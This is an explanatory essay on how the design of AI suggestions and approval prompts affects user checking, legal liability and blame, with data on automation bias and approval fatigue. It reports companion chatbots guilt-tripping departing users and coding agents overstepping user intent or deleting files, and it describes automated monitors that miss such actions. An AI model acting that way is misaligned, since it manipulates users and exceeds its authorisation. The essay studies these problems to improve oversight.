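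*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to companion apps, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. In more than a third, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did, so continuing to reply was poor evidence that people liked the conversation.

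An assistant that ends its replies with offers could use the same tactics. "Before you go, I noticed something odd in the client's folder" exploits the user's curiosity, and it might attract more replies than "Would you like a list of files with identical contents?", which makes clear what the user will get.

Dark patterns can also affect an agent before it makes a suggestion. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave web-browsing agents tasks on pages that contained dark patterns. The patterns steered the agents to the designers' preferred outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with an average of 31 percent for people. A shopping agent could accept a preselected add-on and then present it as its own recommendation. The user would see only the recommendation, and some of the fault could lie with a website that the user never visited.

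### What an average effect shows about one acceptance

Suppose a supplier tests two versions of its deletion box on 2,000 employees at different firms. Each employee receives a list that wrongly includes needed files. Half see a neutral box, and 20 percent of them accept. The other half see a box with a bright Accept button and no link to the list, and 30 percent accept. Because the supplier assigned the boxes at random, the difference is good evidence that the second design caused about 100 extra acceptances among the 1,000 people who saw it. Those acceptances cost about $50,000 at the earlier average of $500 per wrong list.

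The test does not identify those 100 people. The second box produced 300 acceptances, and about 200 of those employees would have accepted the neutral box too. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the design made the difference for any one of them is

(30 − 20) / 30 = 33 percent

This calculation assumes that the second design did not put anyone off. If it led 50 employees to decline who would have accepted the neutral box, then only 150 of the 300 who accepted would also have accepted the neutral box, and the design caused the other 150 acceptances, or half. The acceptance rates are the same in both cases, so the test alone can't distinguish them. It shows only that the probability that the design caused a randomly chosen acceptance is at least one-third.

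A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not. If a court relied on the one-third figure alone, all 300 firms would fail to prove that the design caused their loss, even though it caused at least 100 of the losses. On this kind of figure alone, firms could succeed only if the design more than doubled the acceptance rate. If the second design had raised acceptance from 20 to 45 percent, for example, the figure would be 56 percent, and all 450 firms could succeed, although up to 200 of them would have lost their files anyway.

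By the same calculation, the mild dark patterns in the identity theft experiment account for at least 58 percent of acceptances in the group that saw them, and the aggressive ones for at least 74 percent in theirs. Counting people who dropped out as refusals lowers these figures to 56 and 70 percent. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that consent obtained with dark patterns could be voidable under contract law, meaning the consumer could cancel the agreement. They also propose using A/B tests to set a numerical threshold above which a design would be unlawful.

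Evidence about the individual employee can change how likely it is that the design caused the acceptance. A log might show that the employee refused the same list twice in a neutral box and accepted it only after a redesign, which would be strong evidence that the design was the cause. An employee who had accepted every suggestion for a year, whatever the box looked like, would probably have accepted this one too. The client's lawyers would therefore want the old versions of the box and the employee's past responses, as well as the supplier's test results.

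Proof that the design caused the employee to accept the action would not show that the supplier did anything wrong, because a clear explanation of a useful clean-up also raises acceptance. The supplier's responsibility depends on how the design influenced the employee and what the supplier knew about the likely mistakes. Whether manipulation also makes the employee less blameworthy is a separate moral question.

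### Where the law separates persuasion from manipulation

Consumer law generally lets companies promote what they sell but forbids them to deceive people or get their agreement unfairly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and a law on online subscriptions that requires clear terms and informed consent.

In one of the FTC's largest cases, against Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, the agency did not treat every button press as agreement to buy. It alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy items with a single press, sometimes while they were waking the game from sleep mode or only trying to preview an item. It also alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245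 million for refunds, and the FTC later finalized an order that requires the payment and bars Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent.

Amazon settled a similar dispute over Prime, its paid membership program. The FTC alleged that confusing screens enrolled millions of people without their consent and that Amazon deliberately made canceling difficult. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping." The judge had left much of the disputed conduct for the jury to assess, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*, but Amazon settled days into the trial, so the jury never decided whether that conduct was illegal.

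The FTC continues to bring such cases. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a July complaint about a network of apps in which a $1.99 charge turned into $45 a month. But Bode's *click to cancel* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's general "click to cancel" rule before it took effect, though New York City adopted its own version in July 2026.

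Settlements like the FTC's can refund millions of people without a separate trial about what each of them would have done on a fairer screen. But the accounting firm's client has only one loss and would still have to explain how it happened. The FTC's cases also concerned unwanted charges, so they are only an analogy for unwanted deletions.

One of two relevant EU rules, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions making one choice more prominent, repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The first two closely match unequal buttons and nagging. The article covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably would not apply to an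 assistant on a firm's private drive. It also excludes practices already covered by the EU's older consumer law or its data protection law.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems more broadly but sets a higher bar. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet further conditions:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
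- It leads them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Harm to the client could therefore count, even though the employee was the one manipulated. According to the Act's introductory text, the supplier need not have intended the harm, but ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. A bright Accept button is unlikely to meet these conditions, but an assistant that falsely claimed storage was about to run out to get files deleted would come much closer.

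On November 11, the European Commission proposed a broader rule, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions on it when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analyzed it on November 12. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

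Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording is similar to that of the Digital Services Act, but it would cover every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The proposal also lists practices that would always be unfair. These include false low-stock claims, preselected add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), as well as presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making a highlighted option look like the only one (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*).

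The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act could also cover companion apps that discourage people from leaving. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects. They welcome the Commission's power to add to the list of dark patterns, but leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from problems with AI agents.

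Article 26 sets the rules for agents, meaning software that can make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts or none. They could change that setting at any time and would keep their consumer rights even if the agent acted alone. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer had chosen. For example, a shopping agent that earned a commission on coffee could not reorder it without disclosing the commission and asking first.

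The accounting firm is not a consumer, so these protections would not cover its use of the office assistant. If someone used a similar assistant at home and it offered to delete their holiday photographs, Article 10 could apply to a misleading confirmation box. Article 26 would not apply to the deletion, because deleting photographs does not create a contract.

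## How well people check a suggestion before accepting it

The file assistant's offer is worth making only if the employee catches at least about 80 percent of wrong lists, and the earlier calculation assumed 90 percent. Psychologists first used simulated cockpits to measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and later researchers studied doctors and users of coding tools. A few of the measured rates are above 80 percent, but most are well below. The lowest rates come from people who had already approved dozens of harmless requests.

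### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's bad advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The employee who accepts a list containing a client's only copies makes a commission error. If the assistant normally warns about files with no backup, an employee who overlooks such a file because no warning appeared makes an omission error.

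*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and others, describes an experiment that measured both errors in 80 students. In simulated flights, the students followed a target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

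The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 percent. Students without it had to watch the gauges all the time and missed an average of 0.18, or 3 percent. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid followed this bad advice 65 percent of the time, and 23 percent of them followed it all six times.

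Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A product can therefore improve a user's average performance while making the user worse at catching the product's mistakes.

### Why people check less

A thorough check can cost more than it saves. In the file case, one list in 50 is wrong and a wrong list costs $500 on average, so even a perfect check saves an average of only $10 per list. At $60 an hour, that pays for ten minutes of the employee's time. To check all 4,000 files in ten minutes, the employee would have to open almost seven a second. Skimming the list may make financial sense for the firm, but it does little to protect the client.

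People also defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, time pressure seemed to make errors from automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The experiment produced few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

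Even a little extra work can discourage people from rejecting a suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The same pattern would be bad for someone checking a list of files to delete, because deleting a needed file is much worse than keeping a duplicate.

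In the same experiment, participants caught 82 percent of garbled numbers and about 77 percent of numbers copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognize. The accounting firm's employee faces the harder kind of error, because a file's name doesn't show that the file is irreplaceable. The employee would have to know what the client handed over and what the firm kept elsewhere.

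Trust learned from a usually correct system is another cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists did far worse on mammograms with wrong ratings:

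| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Early experience doesn't always matter this much. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how people judged the rest, though three figures may be too few to change anyone's mind. People's attitudes toward AI before the task were a better predictor, with skeptics catching more errors than people who liked AI. An employee who gets one list each workday, when 98 percent of the lists are right, will see a wrong one about every ten weeks and may not recognize it as wrong.

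People may also check less because they feel that someone or something else is responsible. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. When Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, the pairs made about as many errors, even though both members had instructions to monitor the instruments. At the accounting firm, the employee may assume that the assistant compared the files' contents, and the supplier may assume that the employee will read the list.

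It is unclear whether making people accountable would lead them to check suggestions more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots using airline-style automation and found that holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference either.

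### Trials with AI advice in medicine

Doctors are trained and have strong reasons to be careful, so studying them is a demanding test of whether automation bias persists with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

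The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages include the three cases on which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, first-choice accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower in the group given bad advice. Part of that gap reflects the help this group did not get, since the comparison group had correct advice on every case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the bad advice by itself lowered accuracy.

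A simulation by Biro and colleagues is closer to a suggested action, because the AI drafted replies for physicians to send. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so only 25 to 35 percent dealt with it adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one "sent" at least one reply containing an error.

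Other studies have found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 of those 120 readings (10 percent) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Readers may have agreed with wrong predictions more often than that, because a strict definition probably leaves out those who would have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases.

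Studies may disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The accounting firm's employee knows the work, which should help, but tidying the drive distracts them from that work.

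### Approval fatigue

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and answering so many requests can make users less attentive, which is called approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

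In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which would have violated the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. In one of the seven, which closely resembled the file case, the agent tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Of the 34 people whose approval was required for every action, 12 allowed the deletion. Some of them may have wanted the timesheet gone, so not every approval was necessarily a failure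 to check.

Both experiments made bad requests far more common than they are in ordinary use, which probably kept participants alert. The AI company Anthropic instead tested a single dangerous request among many harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of its permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

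Even a perfect checker would approve the 98 percent of the file assistant's lists that are right, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people weren't reading. The rejected plans are also hard to interpret, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

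With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result applies outside the study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, although they did not know the study was about permission prompts.

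Anthropic also had an interest in finding that people check commands poorly, because its post argued for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check called auto mode. The company reported that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But other evidence on approval fatigue points in the same direction, and Anthropic published the counts behind its percentages.

Incident reports can show what happens after a mistake, which experiments with harmless commands cannot. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The AI model's mistakes were a cause in 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software meant to guard against them were a cause in 218. Many reports involved both. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40 percent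 were unrecoverable. People are more likely to report dramatic losses than minor ones, so these figures do not show how often agents cause such losses in normal use.

### The file case with measured catch rates

The rule for when to suggest an action includes d, the chance that the user catches a wrong suggestion. Replacing the assumed 90 percent with Anthropic's 13.6 percent gives

0.98 × $2 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.136) × $500 = $1.96 − $8.64 = −$6.68

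The suggestion goes from a gain of $0.96 to a loss of $6.68. Asking the employee is then worth only $1.36 more than deleting the files without asking, compared with $9.00 under the original assumption. The table compares this result with those for other catch rates:

| What people checked | Share caught | Expected value per suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 90% | +$0.96 |
| Garbled numbers (Beck and colleagues) | 82% | +$0.16 |
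| An unrequested deletion (Yan) | 64.7% | −$1.57 |
| Unsafe requests in an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | −$3.54 |
| Errors that require knowing the rules (Beck and colleagues) | 31% | −$4.94 |
| A planted dangerous command (Anthropic) | 13.6% | −$6.68 |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | About 5% | −$7.54 |

These figures are illustrative. None of the experiments tested a list of duplicate files, and the 98 percent accuracy and $500 average loss are invented. The conditions also differ, since the employee sees one deletion box a day and a tester has just answered 50 prompts. A dangerous command can be recognizable on sight, whereas a list of 4,000 file names may look fine even to someone who reads it all. That would lower the employee's catch rate, though having real clients to worry about could raise it.

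Still, only the measured rate for garbled numbers is above the 80 percent needed for the suggestion to break even, and of the errors measured, those are the least like a deletion list.

### Better information and training

An explanation gives the user a reason to accept a suggestion, even when the suggestion is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in incorrect advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites similar evidence that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation such as "These files are duplicates because their names and sizes match" might reassure the employee without making the list easier to check.

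Showing users what an action will do is more promising. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of their approval screen. The first described the action briefly, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restrictions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's overall effect.

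| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organized by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the added information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The best screen took about 17 seconds longer than the brief one, which costs $0.28 at $60 an hour. In the file case, raising the catch rate from 45 to 76 percent would save about $3.08 per suggestion, so the extra reading would be well worth it. But the suggestion would still lose money, because 76 percent is below the break-even rate.

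Flagging doubtful advice can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one worked. A green rating on a wrong recommendation could also cause omission errors.

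Skitka taught some students about automation bias and how to avoid it. They followed bad advice 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 times for students with ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to automation bias. Telling students that they must verify the aid's advice had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation. A line in the employee's handbook about checking AI suggestions would probably do no better.

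### Pauses and fewer approvals

A forced pause gives people time to check, but they may not use it for that. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent on the task and accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate once the researchers controlled for other differences. Neither result shows what a compulsory delay would do. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's dark pattern experiment, a design that greatly increased acceptance included a timer that kept people on pages of information. A pause is more likely to help if the user has something specific to do, such as opening the three files where the assistant's confidence is lowest. The extra work should be required before accepting a suggestion, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that requiring it for refusal would let more mistakes through.

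Asking users for approval less often should reduce fatigue. One way is to let routine actions run without approval inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can affect. Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Another way is to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that plans give users more context than most approval prompts in current products, which contain a single line of raw command and leave very little to judge.

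The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users do engage with plans. But Anthropic did not report testing users with a dangerous plan, so these data don't show how many would catch one. Larger approvals also raise the stakes of each click, as with a surgeon who approved 30 orders at once. The file assistant already asks for a single approval covering 4,000 files, so its problem may be that the approval is too large.

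Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. They received about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked about every action.

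Participants chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, so the rules themselves were not too permissive. But they then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40 percent among participants who were asked to approve every action. For the old timesheet, the figures were 59 and 35 percent. Having set rules may have made people feel protected. But Yan assigned all of the later recruits to the group that set rules, to increase its size, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

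### Automated screening

Another AI system can check actions before they run. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. If a check performed equally well on the file assistant's lists, the expected value would be +$0.86 per suggestion without human review. Adding reviewers like those testers would be worth another six cents per suggestion, which pays for less than four seconds of their time.

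Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each.

Automated checks do worse on some real cases than on planted ones. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It often identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to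 live systems themselves.

Users may also have little say over how such a check works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, finds that the only alternative to repeated prompts that commercial agents offer is often an AI reviewer. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

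The supplier could check for duplicate files with ordinary software, which is simpler than relying on a tired employee or a second AI model. Such software can compare the full contents of two files and establish whether they are identical, which would have kept the client's only copies off the list. The employee could then concentrate on whether the firm has a reason to keep both copies, which the software cannot determine.

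### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, as quoted by activeMind.legal.

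These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review. An assistant that tidies an accounting firm's drive probably falls outside this category.

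Even where Article 14 applies, making people aware of automation bias has a limited effect. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. At the accounting firm, those causes would include the number of prompts an employee must answer in a day and a box that does not show whether the assistant compared the files' contents. The firm could limit the prompts, and the supplier could change the box.

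## Whether an accepted suggestion is the user's own act

The employee could still be to blame even if many people would have clicked Accept without checking the list. Many drivers speed, and each is still responsible for the crashes they cause. The employee meant to delete the files on the list but did not mean to delete a client's only copies. The moral question is whether the employee, the supplier or both should answer for the loss of those copies.

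### The user was free to refuse

Nobody threatened the employee, and refusing would only have used some of the firm's storage space. Acting on someone else's idea is still a choice, as when a person drives home drunk at a friend's suggestion. Approval would also mean little if the person who gave it could disown the result. A manager who approves an invoice is responsible for it, even though a clerk prepared it.

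The design of the box may have influenced the employee without stopping them from thinking. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) argues that a person can reason well under the influence of a nudge. Many of the mental shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules, and people can set them aside when they see a better way to reason. "Accept what a reliable assistant recommends" is a rule of this kind. If 98 percent of the assistant's lists are right, the rule works well for the employee on most days.

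If the employee reasoned sensibly, as this defense claims, the decision was theirs, but they are also less to blame for it. Someone who follows a sensible rule and gets an unlucky result has made a choice but has not necessarily done wrong. An employee who suspected the list was faulty and clicked anyway would deserve much more blame.

The employee was only partly at fault for not knowing that a few of the 4,000 files were originals. Ignorance is a poor excuse when a person could easily have found out the truth, and the employee could have opened some files. But a reasonable spot check would probably have missed the originals.

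### The supplier set up the choice

The supplier decided whether and when the assistant would offer to delete files, and what the box would show. It also let the assistant label files as duplicates without comparing their contents. The employee only answered a yes-or-no question that someone else had written.

The supplier might reply that it had to word the box somehow, and that any layout favors one answer over another. Some defenders of nudges make the same argument about doctors, who must mention either an operation's survival rate or its death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers a counterexample. On a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, a man deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The crowding does not excuse him, and the need for some wording likewise does not excuse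 wording that the supplier picked because it discourages checking.

Whether such a box manipulates the employee depends on how manipulation is defined. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. A button color that the supplier picked because it raised acceptance in tests might qualify. But people also commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are easy to notice. The definition could cover them if it required the purpose to be hidden, rather than the influence itself. An employee who notices that a box keeps reappearing may not realize that the supplier judges its product by acceptances.

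Parmer also worries that designers can use people's good reasoning to lead them toward the designers' own ends. The employee is sensible to trust a usually reliable assistant, but a supplier could exploit that trust by labeling whatever benefits the supplier as "Recommended."

It is less clear how far manipulation excuses the person who gives in to it. Medical ethicists widely hold that it undermines a patient's consent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have explored whether everyday manipulation also makes people less responsible for what they do. In the file case, the supplier meant no harm and may have been careless with its wording. The better complaint is that it presented a guess as a fact, which would be wrong whether or not it counts as manipulation.

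### Both can be responsible

If a financial adviser recommends an investment without researching it, and the client buys it without reading the documents, both have been careless. Neither can escape blame by pointing out that the other suggested or agreed to the investment.

Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose two employees, unaware of each other, each order the deletion of the same file, and either order would have been enough. Each is as responsible as if the other had not given an order.

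The original case is harder, because the loss required both the suggestion and the acceptance. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who supplies only part of the cause is less responsible than someone who supplies all of it. But even if they are, it is because they contributed less. Suppose a freak hardware fault, rather than a careless supplier, had put the client's records on the list. The employee would have had the same information and the same reasons to check. The supplier's carelessness therefore does not, by itself, make the employee any less careless.

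Compensation works differently from blame because the payments should add up to the client's $100,000. Jurors who divide fault do so in percentages, but a party who owes 60 percent of the compensation does not necessarily bear 60 percent of the blame.

Answering "both" can become a way to avoid judging anyone. It is useful only with an account of what each party did wrong and how serious each wrong was.

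### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the employee had typed "delete the duplicates" and received the same list in the same box. The detector would be just as faulty and the client's records just as valuable, so the employee would have the same reasons to check. But the employee would have asked for the deletion, so the supplier would not have put files at risk unprompted. The employee might also deserve slightly more blame, because someone who sets out to delete files has had a chance to think about backups, while a suggestion can arrive in the middle of other work. Who raised the idea therefore seems to affect the supplier's blame more than the employee's.

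The employee's blame depends more heavily on what the screen disclosed. If the box had clearly stated that the assistant had not compared the files' contents, an employee who accepted would have knowingly taken a risk with someone else's records. If it had falsely stated that the contents were identical, the employee would deserve almost no blame. A box labeled only "duplicates" is closer to the false statement, because most people take a duplicate to be an identical copy. Even a clear warning would not fully excuse the supplier, since it could have compared the contents instead.

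Time pressure can partly excuse a bad decision. Suppose the box appears an hour before a tax deadline and blocks the screen until the employee answers. *Situational dependence and blames arrow* (2024) argues that people who act wrongly under pressure from their circumstances are sometimes not very blameworthy, and that others are bad at noticing such pressure. A manager who reads the log months later will see that the employee clicked, but won't see the deadline. The excuse is weaker if the employee could have postponed the decision with one click. If the pressure came from a countdown the supplier added, the supplier also bears more responsibility.

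Expertise increases blame only for mistakes that it helps a person catch. A senior accountant who knows that a client hands over original documents has more reason to open the client's folder than a new temp does. But knowing the client does not help the accountant understand how the software finds duplicates. If the software does not show its method, neither the accountant nor the temp can judge it.

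The supplier is more blameworthy if it knew about earlier errors. Suppose 200 customers had complained about lost originals and the supplier kept the word "duplicates" in the box. The supplier would then have chosen to expose customers to a known danger, whereas without the complaints it might only have been careless. A supplier that never tested its detector could not fairly plead ignorance either. The employee's blame would stay the same, because they knew nothing about the complaints. If the supplier had warned the accounting firm and the firm had not told its staff, much of the added blame would fall on the firm.

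In the original case, the supplier seems more blameworthy than the employee. The employee could have been more careful, but the supplier gave a misleading description and was better placed to know it was misleading.

### The moral crumple zone

Accident investigators may still focus on the employee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

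One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. The press at first blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

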